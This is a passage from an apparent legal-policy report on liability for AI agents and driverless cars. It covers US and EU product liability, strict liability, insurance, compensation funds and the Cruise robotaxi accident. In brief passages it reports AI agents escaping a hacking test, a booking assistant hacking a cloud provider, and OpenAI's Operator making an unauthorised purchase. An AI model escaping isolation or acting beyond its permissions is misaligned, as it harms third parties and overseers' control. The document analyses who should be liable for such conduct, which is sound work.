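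In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court limited the consumer expectations test to products that people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary people know that a bottle should not explode, but they have no settled idea of how often a scheduling agent should make a mistake, so a claim over the surgery list would probably be decided under the risk-benefit test. That test is easier for claimants in California than in many other states, which expect them to identify a reasonable alternative design. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant in California proves that the design caused her injury, the maker has to justify the design.

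The model that misranked the heart patient is identical to the one that ranked thousands of others correctly, so it does not depart from its design as a cracked bottle does. This counts against calling the bad ranking a manufacturing defect, which the family's lawyer might prefer to do because the quality of the design would then be no defence.

The risk-benefit test can be applied to failures that never repeat, because it compares whole designs. Suppose the agent makes 10 million decisions a year across all its hospitals, and 100 of them are fatal errors. A version that needs a doctor's approval to move an urgent patient would prevent 60 of those deaths, but the wait for approval would cause 10 others. It would also cost $50 million a year more to run. The net 50 lives saved are worth $250 million at $5 million each, which is more than the added cost, so the original design is defective.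 The family does not have to explain why the agent made this error, but it must show that the safer version would probably have saved this patient. A 60% chance that it would have done so is just enough.

This is close to Hand's formula, and design claims often resemble negligence claims in practice. Design claims mainly help a family that can show what was wrong with the agent but not who was careless in building it.

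### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

Before a court applies either test, it has to accept that the software is a product. American courts have usually treated software as a service, so an injured person has to prove negligence or rely on a contract.

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on an app called Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). Garcia's product claims could therefore rest on the app's failure to check users' ages, but not on a chatbot's expression of a harmful idea.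 The judge also let her proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that the underlying model had begun there (Goldman, 2025, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). This could matter to companies that supply a model for someone else's agent.

The trial judge's ruling in *Garcia* does not bind other courts, and the case settled before anyone had to prove a defect, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that trial courts have been inconsistent about whether apps are products. In the California social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that platforms are services because nobody can touch them and everyone uses them differently. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Another California judge, in a case about drug sales over Snapchat,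 called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. The federal judge handling similar suits examined each feature separately.

A California court has coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm (The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). McWaters and Stubblefield read the title of the proceeding, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a sign that courts are receptive to such claims, though the title does not settle the question. In suits over a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google argues that a chatbot's outputs change too much for product liability to apply (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported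 In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

Google's argument is strongest when the alleged defect is a particular output and weaker when it is a missing safeguard, because every customer receives the software without that safeguard. SCOCAblog argues that courts should extend product liability, and compares an app to a hammer, which is a product whatever the buyer builds with it.

AI agents may also be easier to classify as products than chatbots. Courts hesitate to call ideas and words products, partly to protect free speech, but an agent that moves a patient down a list does not express an idea. The court in *Garcia* relied on an earlier Florida case in which the judge treated Lyft's app as a product. In that case, someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design for distracting the driver. A developer could still argue that it sells hospitals an online scheduling service rather than a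 product.

### The EU's definition and the undiscoverable risk

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or over the internet. It exempts only free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, how it interacts with other products, and how its ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A developer can therefore be liable for harm that results from what its agent learns after sale. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

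Under the revised Directive, makers still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, a defence that seems to suit opaque AI. The test is objective, so it does not help a developer that merely failed to look. Under the old rules, what mattered was the state of knowledge when the maker put the product into circulation. The revised Directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the maker's control, which may be years for a model that the developer keeps updating. A maker also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from an update or from the lack of a needed safety update. Member states may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects for particular types of product.

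An English case under the old rules suggests how courts might apply the defence to rare errors. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence protects makers only from unknown risks, and not from a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular bag. A developer that knows its agent misranks 1 list in 1,000 is in much the same position as the blood authority.

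The developer would do better to argue that an agent with such an error rate is not defective. In the blood case, the court held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, but later English judges have been more willing to weigh a product's benefits and the difficulty of avoiding its risks. If the agent saves far more patients than it harms, a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from it.

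### Dangerous activities

An older kind of strict liability applies to certain activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. Under the *Third Restatement of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

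Scheduling surgery with an AI agent would probably fail this test, since AI is now in common use and careful checks can prevent most of the harm. Testing the hacking ability of a powerful model with its filters off is a better candidate, because few firms do it and escaped agents can cause serious harm far away. OpenAI's defence strengthens the case for strict liability, because if its agents escaped through flaws that nobody could have known about, reasonable care may not be enough to make such tests safe. But a court might decide that better isolation would have been enough, and the *Restatement* rule also requires physical harm, which the Hugging Face attack did not obviously cause.

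Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability in a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He found negligence law adequate because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. He explained that strict liability is useful when care cannot remove the danger and the remaining remedy is to do the activity elsewhere or less often.

### How often to run the agent

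Posner's reasoning drew on the economist Steven Shavell's article *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Shavell pointed out that negligence law makes people careful but does little to limit how much of a risky activity they do. A careful driver does not have to pay for accidents she causes, so the law gives her no reason to skip an unnecessary trip, even though each trip adds some danger to others.

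Suppose a hospital can let its agent reorganise the surgery list up to four times a night. Each run takes reasonable care but still causes an average of $300 of harm to patients. The first run saves the most money, and later ones add less:

| Run | Extra saving | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |
| Second | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Third | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
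| Fourth | $50 | $300 | −$250 |

Under negligence, the hospital pays for none of the harm, so it runs the agent four times and the net benefit is $550. Under strict liability, it pays $300 a run, stops after two, and the net benefit rises to $900.

A court could in theory find the third run careless, but it would need to know how much each run was worth, which courts seldom ask. They are more likely to ask whether the hospital should have used the agent at all. This matters especially for software, because running an agent a thousand more times costs so little that the harm to others may be the main reason to limit the number of runs.

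Shavell also noted a drawback of strict liability, which is that it gives victims less reason to limit their own exposure. This matters if they can avoid accidents more cheaply than the defendant. A patient under anaesthetic cannot do so, but a business that gives a fallible AI agent its bank login might be able to.

### Charging for disasters before they happen

Some AI accidents could be so large that nobody could pay for them. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion, liability for a $1 trillion disaster deters it no more than liability for a $10 billion one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for such disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident came close to being one.

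Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing that $1 trillion disaster. Victims could never collect $990 billion of it, so the expected uncollectable harm is:

1/10,000 × $990 billion = $99 million a year

Suppose the agents also cause ten smaller accidents a year, each costing $2 million, through the same kind of failure. Adding $9.9 million of punitive damages to each would make the developer bear the whole expected cost. It would then have a reason to spend up to $99 million a year on preventing a disaster it could not fully pay for.

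Weil would add the extra damages to the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the larger risk. If only two of the ten accidents resembled the potential disaster, the extra damages would be $49.5 million for each of those two. There would be none for the heart patient's death, because a misranked surgery list cannot grow into a catastrophe. They might be very large if an agent broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers.

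Weil's proposal would require American courts to award punitive damages without the malicious or reckless conduct they normally require. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. The $9.9 million award is about five times the compensation, but if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, each award would have to be $99 million, or about fifty times the compensation.

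The more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by as much. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would at least pay something for a risk that ordinary damages leave out, but a legislature could set a scale of payments that is more consistent than jury awards.

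### The objections to strict liability

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that strict liability would punish AI developers unduly and inhibit innovation. In principle, strict liability should discourage only uses that do more harm than good, since a firm with a valuable product can pay for the accidents and still profit. But a developer that pays for all the harm its tool causes and collects only a small part of the benefit may withdraw the tool, even if it saves many lives and patients would be better off with it.

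Applying strict liability only to AI can also favour more dangerous alternatives. Suppose human clerks cause 3 deaths per 100,000 decisions and courts find carelessness in a third of those deaths, so the hospital pays damages for 1. An AI agent causes 1.5 deaths over the same number of decisions, and under strict liability the hospital pays for all of them. The hospital would save on damages by keeping the clerks, even though they cause twice as many deaths. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same liability rule to clerks and agents.

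Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the law professor Anat Lior, who advises the insurer Relm, would apply strict liability now. Lior expects a shift to negligence once the industry has developed safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags. Lior's timing makes sense because negligence works better once there is an accepted standard of care. However, judges are unlikely to make such a change on their own. A July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, also described by Douglas, found that courts mostly relied on existing doctrines.

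A second objection is that defendants may be too poor to pay. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can lose at most $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000. It would therefore not spend $300,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk. Strict liability doesn't solve this, and may encourage large firms to put dangerous agents in small companies.

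Erdélyi and Erdélyi also complain that strict liability merely sidesteps the problem of foreseeability. It sidesteps only part of the problem. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at an English tannery seeped through the ground and contaminated a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable under *Rylands*, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. The American rule also applies only to activities with a foreseeable risk.

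Strict liability therefore removes the dispute over whether the defendant took reasonable care, but often leaves the dispute over whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. That is enough for the heart patient's family, since a fatal delay is an obvious danger of misranking patients. It helps the victims of Alice's booking assistant less, because the assistant's maker could still argue that nobody expects such a program to hack into a cloud provider. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to specify that liability extends to unforeseeable kinds of harm.

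Proof of causation also remains necessary. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think it will often be impossible to separate a person's contribution from the AI's. They would replace that inquiry with strict liability for whole enterprises or no-fault schemes for particular sectors.

### How insurers price what they cannot explain

An insurer can cover an agent's failures if it can learn how often they happen, even if it doesn't know why. Life insurers make money without knowing which customers will die this year. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals that use scheduling agents, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $5 million claim. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $50 million, so it charges each hospital $100,000 plus a share of its own costs and profit. If the failures are independent, the insurer can keep enough money in reserve, because it will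 face between 4 and 16 claims in about 19 years out of 20, and more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years.

Insurance can also reward precautions. If a monitor halves the risk, the insurer can cut the hospital's premium by $50,000, and the hospital will install any monitor that costs less than that. The insurer has to check that the monitor is running, because an insured hospital has less reason to keep it working.

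Insurers can't price this risk reliably without a record of losses. Suppose 100 hospitals have used an agent for three years without a claim. By the rule of three, the yearly risk at each hospital could still be as high as 1%, so if a claim would cost $5 million, a fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $50,000. If the developer then replaces the model, even that record may no longer apply. Haykel (2025) adds in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that AI agents work in so many settings that losses in one are a poor guide to losses in another. He wants the federal government to run an incident reporting programme, which would give insurers some of the missing data.

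A worse problem is that failures may not be independent. If all 500 hospitals use the same model, one bad update could affect every list on the same night. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening each year and there are no other claims. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but it now comes as a single $2.5 billion bill about once in 50 years, which an insurer cannot pay if it has collected premiums for only three years.

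### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Most insurance for AI accidents is unintended. Ordinary policies for doctors or technology firms often neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, and insurers call the resulting cover "silent". Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent. Douglas also cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses.

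Some insurers have started to refuse cover for AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes claims involving generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

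Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the insurer assessed it to 85% later, the policy could cover the resulting losses. This suits opaque systems because the insurer can measure performance without having to explain it. But the policy might not pay if an agent kills a patient while keeping to its expected error rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

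The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is small compared with the claims a major accident could produce.

Lior doubts that AI exclusions will become universal. AI is spreading into so many activities that a policy that excludes it might cover very little. She expects insurers to rewrite their ordinary policies after the first big loss.

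### Compulsory cover and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to defendants who cannot pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI, along with strict liability of up to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission did not take up the proposal. Weil would require developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models' abilities are. Insurers could probably cover most companies that use agents. If no insurer will cover the largest risks, however, requiring insurance would in effect ban the activities that create them.

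The American nuclear industry shares its losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Most of the money is due only after an accident, so nobody has to calculate a premium for something that has hardly ever happened. Sharing losses also gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, and one disaster might ruin several of them together.

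A compensation fund pays victims directly. The US vaccine injury programme, financed by the industry, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. The federal oil spill fund pays when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter, so polluters still have a reason to be careful. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on those that protect bank customers and funded at least partly by the AI industry. These would cover people who have no realistic prospect of compensation through the courts because the harm was unforeseeable or suing would cost too much.

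A fund also avoids disputes about the victim's own mistakes. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on groceries for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler without his permission, after he had logged it into his shopping account. Haykel points out that in four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault cannot recover anything in a negligence claim. He suggests starting with a trial fund for narrow cases such as unauthorised payments, where it is fairly clear what happened and how much the victim lost.

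Injuries are harder. Haykel suggests that administrators would need only to verify that harm occurred and fell into a covered category, but the heart patient was already critically ill, so somebody would still have to decide whether he died of the delay or of his disease. New Zealand, which compensates accidental injuries from public funds and largely bars people from suing over them, already faces this problem. Its scheme can cover a failure to treat a patient in time, but not an injury that is wholly or substantially due to the patient's underlying condition. It also excludes injuries caused solely by a decision about allocating resources, and officials might argue that a surgery list is such a decision.

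If joining a compensation fund is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others. If everyone pays the same, nobody saves money by being careful. Haykel therefore favours mixed schemes, in which a fund pays quickly for smaller losses and victims of serious harm can still sue.

### Liability bills in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed conflicting rules on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. It would settle the dispute that began with *Garcia* over whether AI systems are products, but a claimant would still have to prove a defect or another ground of liability.

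The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from claims over errors made when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. Haykel explains that a developer would have to publish details of the system's training data, limits and known failures, and would lose protection if it acted recklessly. Making the professional responsible is reasonable for a radiologist who can check an AI's reading against the scan, but a surgeon cannot check an agent's changes to her operating list while she is asleep.

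Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has called for both civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

The states are just as divided. The Illinois bill would shield developers from liability for the largest disasters. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against injury claims. A Rhode Island bill of 2025, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The victim would not have to prove that anyone at the developer had been careless. This would largely remove the incentive to keep clerks who kill more patients than the agent does, because the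 same conduct would lead to liability in both cases. But the heart patient's family would still get nothing if a careful clerk could have made the same mistake.

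## Driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis have carried the public in American cities since 2020, and the companies that run them must report crashes to the federal government. No other AI system that acts without an operator has such a long public record of accidents. Britain and Germany have also passed laws that specify who is responsible for a car when nobody is driving it.

### The Cruise accident

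On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Nobody was supervising the taxi remotely in real time. The light turned green, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked clear of the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

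| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
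| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi's video while it is still moving |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of the engineering firm Exponent, which blamed three errors. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It therefore treated the crash as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic. The manoeuvre ended early because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

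### What Cruise could have foreseen

Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision. Few people would have predicted that exact sequence, but any driver knows that a person can suddenly appear in the road. A similar sequence happened later, in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo taxi in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

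It is less clear that Cruise could have prevented the first impact. Cruise maintains that its taxi "unavoidably struck her". Koopman replies that, as Exponent's own analysis showed, the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. But she was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds, and most human drivers need longer to react. A court would probably excuse the impact if it compared the taxi with a careful human driver, but might not if it asked what a careful designer could achieve, especially as the taxi's camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier.

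The dragging is much harder to excuse. A person just hit by a car may be lying under it, so moving the car may injure her further. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The taxi's software had initially braked because the object ahead might be a person. Cruise could have programmed the car to stay still until its remote staff had looked at the video, which they were able to do within five seconds.

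The woman would not have needed to show that Cruise could foresee the Nissan's part in the accident. The danger was obvious even though the injury happened in a strange way, as with the burned boy in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Cruise could still have argued that the Nissan's driver should pay for the injuries from the first collision. No court decided these questions because Cruise settled with the woman.

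### When the fallback does the harm

The taxi pulled over to try to reach a fallback state, the condition a system puts itself in when it cannot safely continue. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is too strong, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, because stranded taxis had blocked San Francisco's streets and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained. Stopped cars can also cause wider disruption. When a power cut darkened the city's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they should do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

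The best fallback therefore depends on the situation, and a car is most likely to misread the situation just after a collision. Koopman would not let the car move until its software had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, or, failing that, until a person had checked. Moving on a wrong assumption can crush someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a few seconds.

Cruise's remote staff could not have served as operators, because they connected after the taxi had started to move. Waymo also uses remote assistance, in which a car requests information from a person about an unusual situation, whereas in remote driving a person controls the steering and brakes from elsewhere. Remote assistance works when the car detects that it needs help and can safely wait for it, but the Cruise taxi neither detected that it needed help nor waited. Koopman thinks a safety driver in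 the car could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

The remote staff did not call an ambulance either, as far as the investigation reports show; a bystander called one. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, said Cruise did not mention the dragging when they met the next day. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. A year later, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

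Most of this account depends on reports that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, has both Cruise and GM as clients, and that the report contains almost nothing about GM's part. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, which makes their admissions about the dragging more convincing.

### How often driverless cars crash

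After the accident, Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road by calling the event extremely rare and pointing to the company's overall safety record. Researchers need crash counts and miles driven to test such a claim. The federal government requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for the comparison.

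Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a third study, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that counted insurance claims instead of crashes.

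| Study | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, 81% fewer with an injury |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |

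Companies report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, which is the main difficulty in comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving several firms and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of them. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

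Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

Estimates of the human crash rate vary widely with the method used. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars usually drive and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use police records from the whole urban area without that addition, but they also leave out Waymo's most minor crashes. It is reassuring that the two methods still produce similar estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes.

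Part of the reduction comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from all operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. They do not explain why driverless cars so rarely run into the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it.

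Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used an AI model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do. There is little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The evidence also does not cover freeways or other companies. A good average safety record does not show that every manoeuvre is reasonable, since a fleet could crash far less often than human drivers and still drag the few pedestrians it hits.

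### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update. If it works, a single update can repair a fault that affects a whole fleet. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could hit gates and chains. In December it issued another recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights.

Waymo said the school-bus fix was in place by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but if one of its cars now hits a child getting off a bus, Waymo will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

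NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, are also examining a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

The most drastic intervention came when the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another incident involved police vehicles on Highway 280. A video showed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere after the ban, its second halt of the year in California.

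Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all of its cars, which number 4,488 according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. The other followed a collision that happened after a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated its cars to fix that problem.

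Waymo reported no collisions in the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents would not have raised its crash rate even if the studies had covered freeways. A regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would have acted only after a car had hit a road worker. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that federal data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

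### Britain: a company for the driving and an insurer for the victim

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the responsibilities a human driver used to have between companies. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs red lights, the regulator can fine that company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. A person who sits ready to take over is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

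For journeys with nobody in charge, such as a trip in a driverless taxi, the Act also requires a licensed operator. This is a company, rather than a person watching each car, that oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. If the Cruise accident had happened in London under the Act, the authorised company would have been responsible for the decision to pull over, and the operator might have been responsible for the failure to call an ambulance. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and it creates inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

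The Act requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average in the American crash studies, which include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's 68% reduction therefore does not by itself show that its cars would meet the Act's standard.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software's developer. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can reduce the payment if she was partly at fault, for instance by crossing against a signal.

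The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as self-driving. The government had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

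### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since July 2021. Its law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. For example, if a parked lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops and proposes a route, and the supervisor decides whether it may proceed. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

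The supervisor required by German law would probably not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise taxi moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so a supervisor who connected a few seconds later would have been as late as Cruise's staff. The law requires a car to enter its fallback state by itself when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. The supervisor must then contact any passengers and take safety measures.

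In Germany, a car's registered keeper is liable without fault, but the limits double when the car drives itself, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage. The keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability. The car must record data when the supervisor intervenes or an accident or near miss occurs, which gives investigators evidence that a surgery list normally lacks.

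### How American states differ

In the United States, NHTSA oversees vehicle defects and recalls, while the states decide who may operate a driverless car and who is liable for an accident. California requires permits from both the DMV and the regulator of paid passenger services. Since July 2026, police in the state have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas originally let companies operate without a special permit, but a 2025 law requires state authorisation.

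States also disagree about who counts as the driver. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, while Florida treats the system itself as the operator. These definitions mostly do not determine who compensates an injured person, who normally has to rely on negligence or product liability law. No American state's rules resolve disputes over fault as simply as the British insurance rule does.

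### What would carry over to software agents

The British division of responsibility could also apply outside driving. For the agent that ranks surgery patients, the company that adapted it could answer for how it ranks them, and the hospital could answer for running it overnight. Both would have to accept these roles before the agent started work, so the family of a patient who died would know whom to approach. Unlike a car with a number plate, however, an agent may leave no sign of who sent it, so agents would need something like registration before strangers could use such a system.

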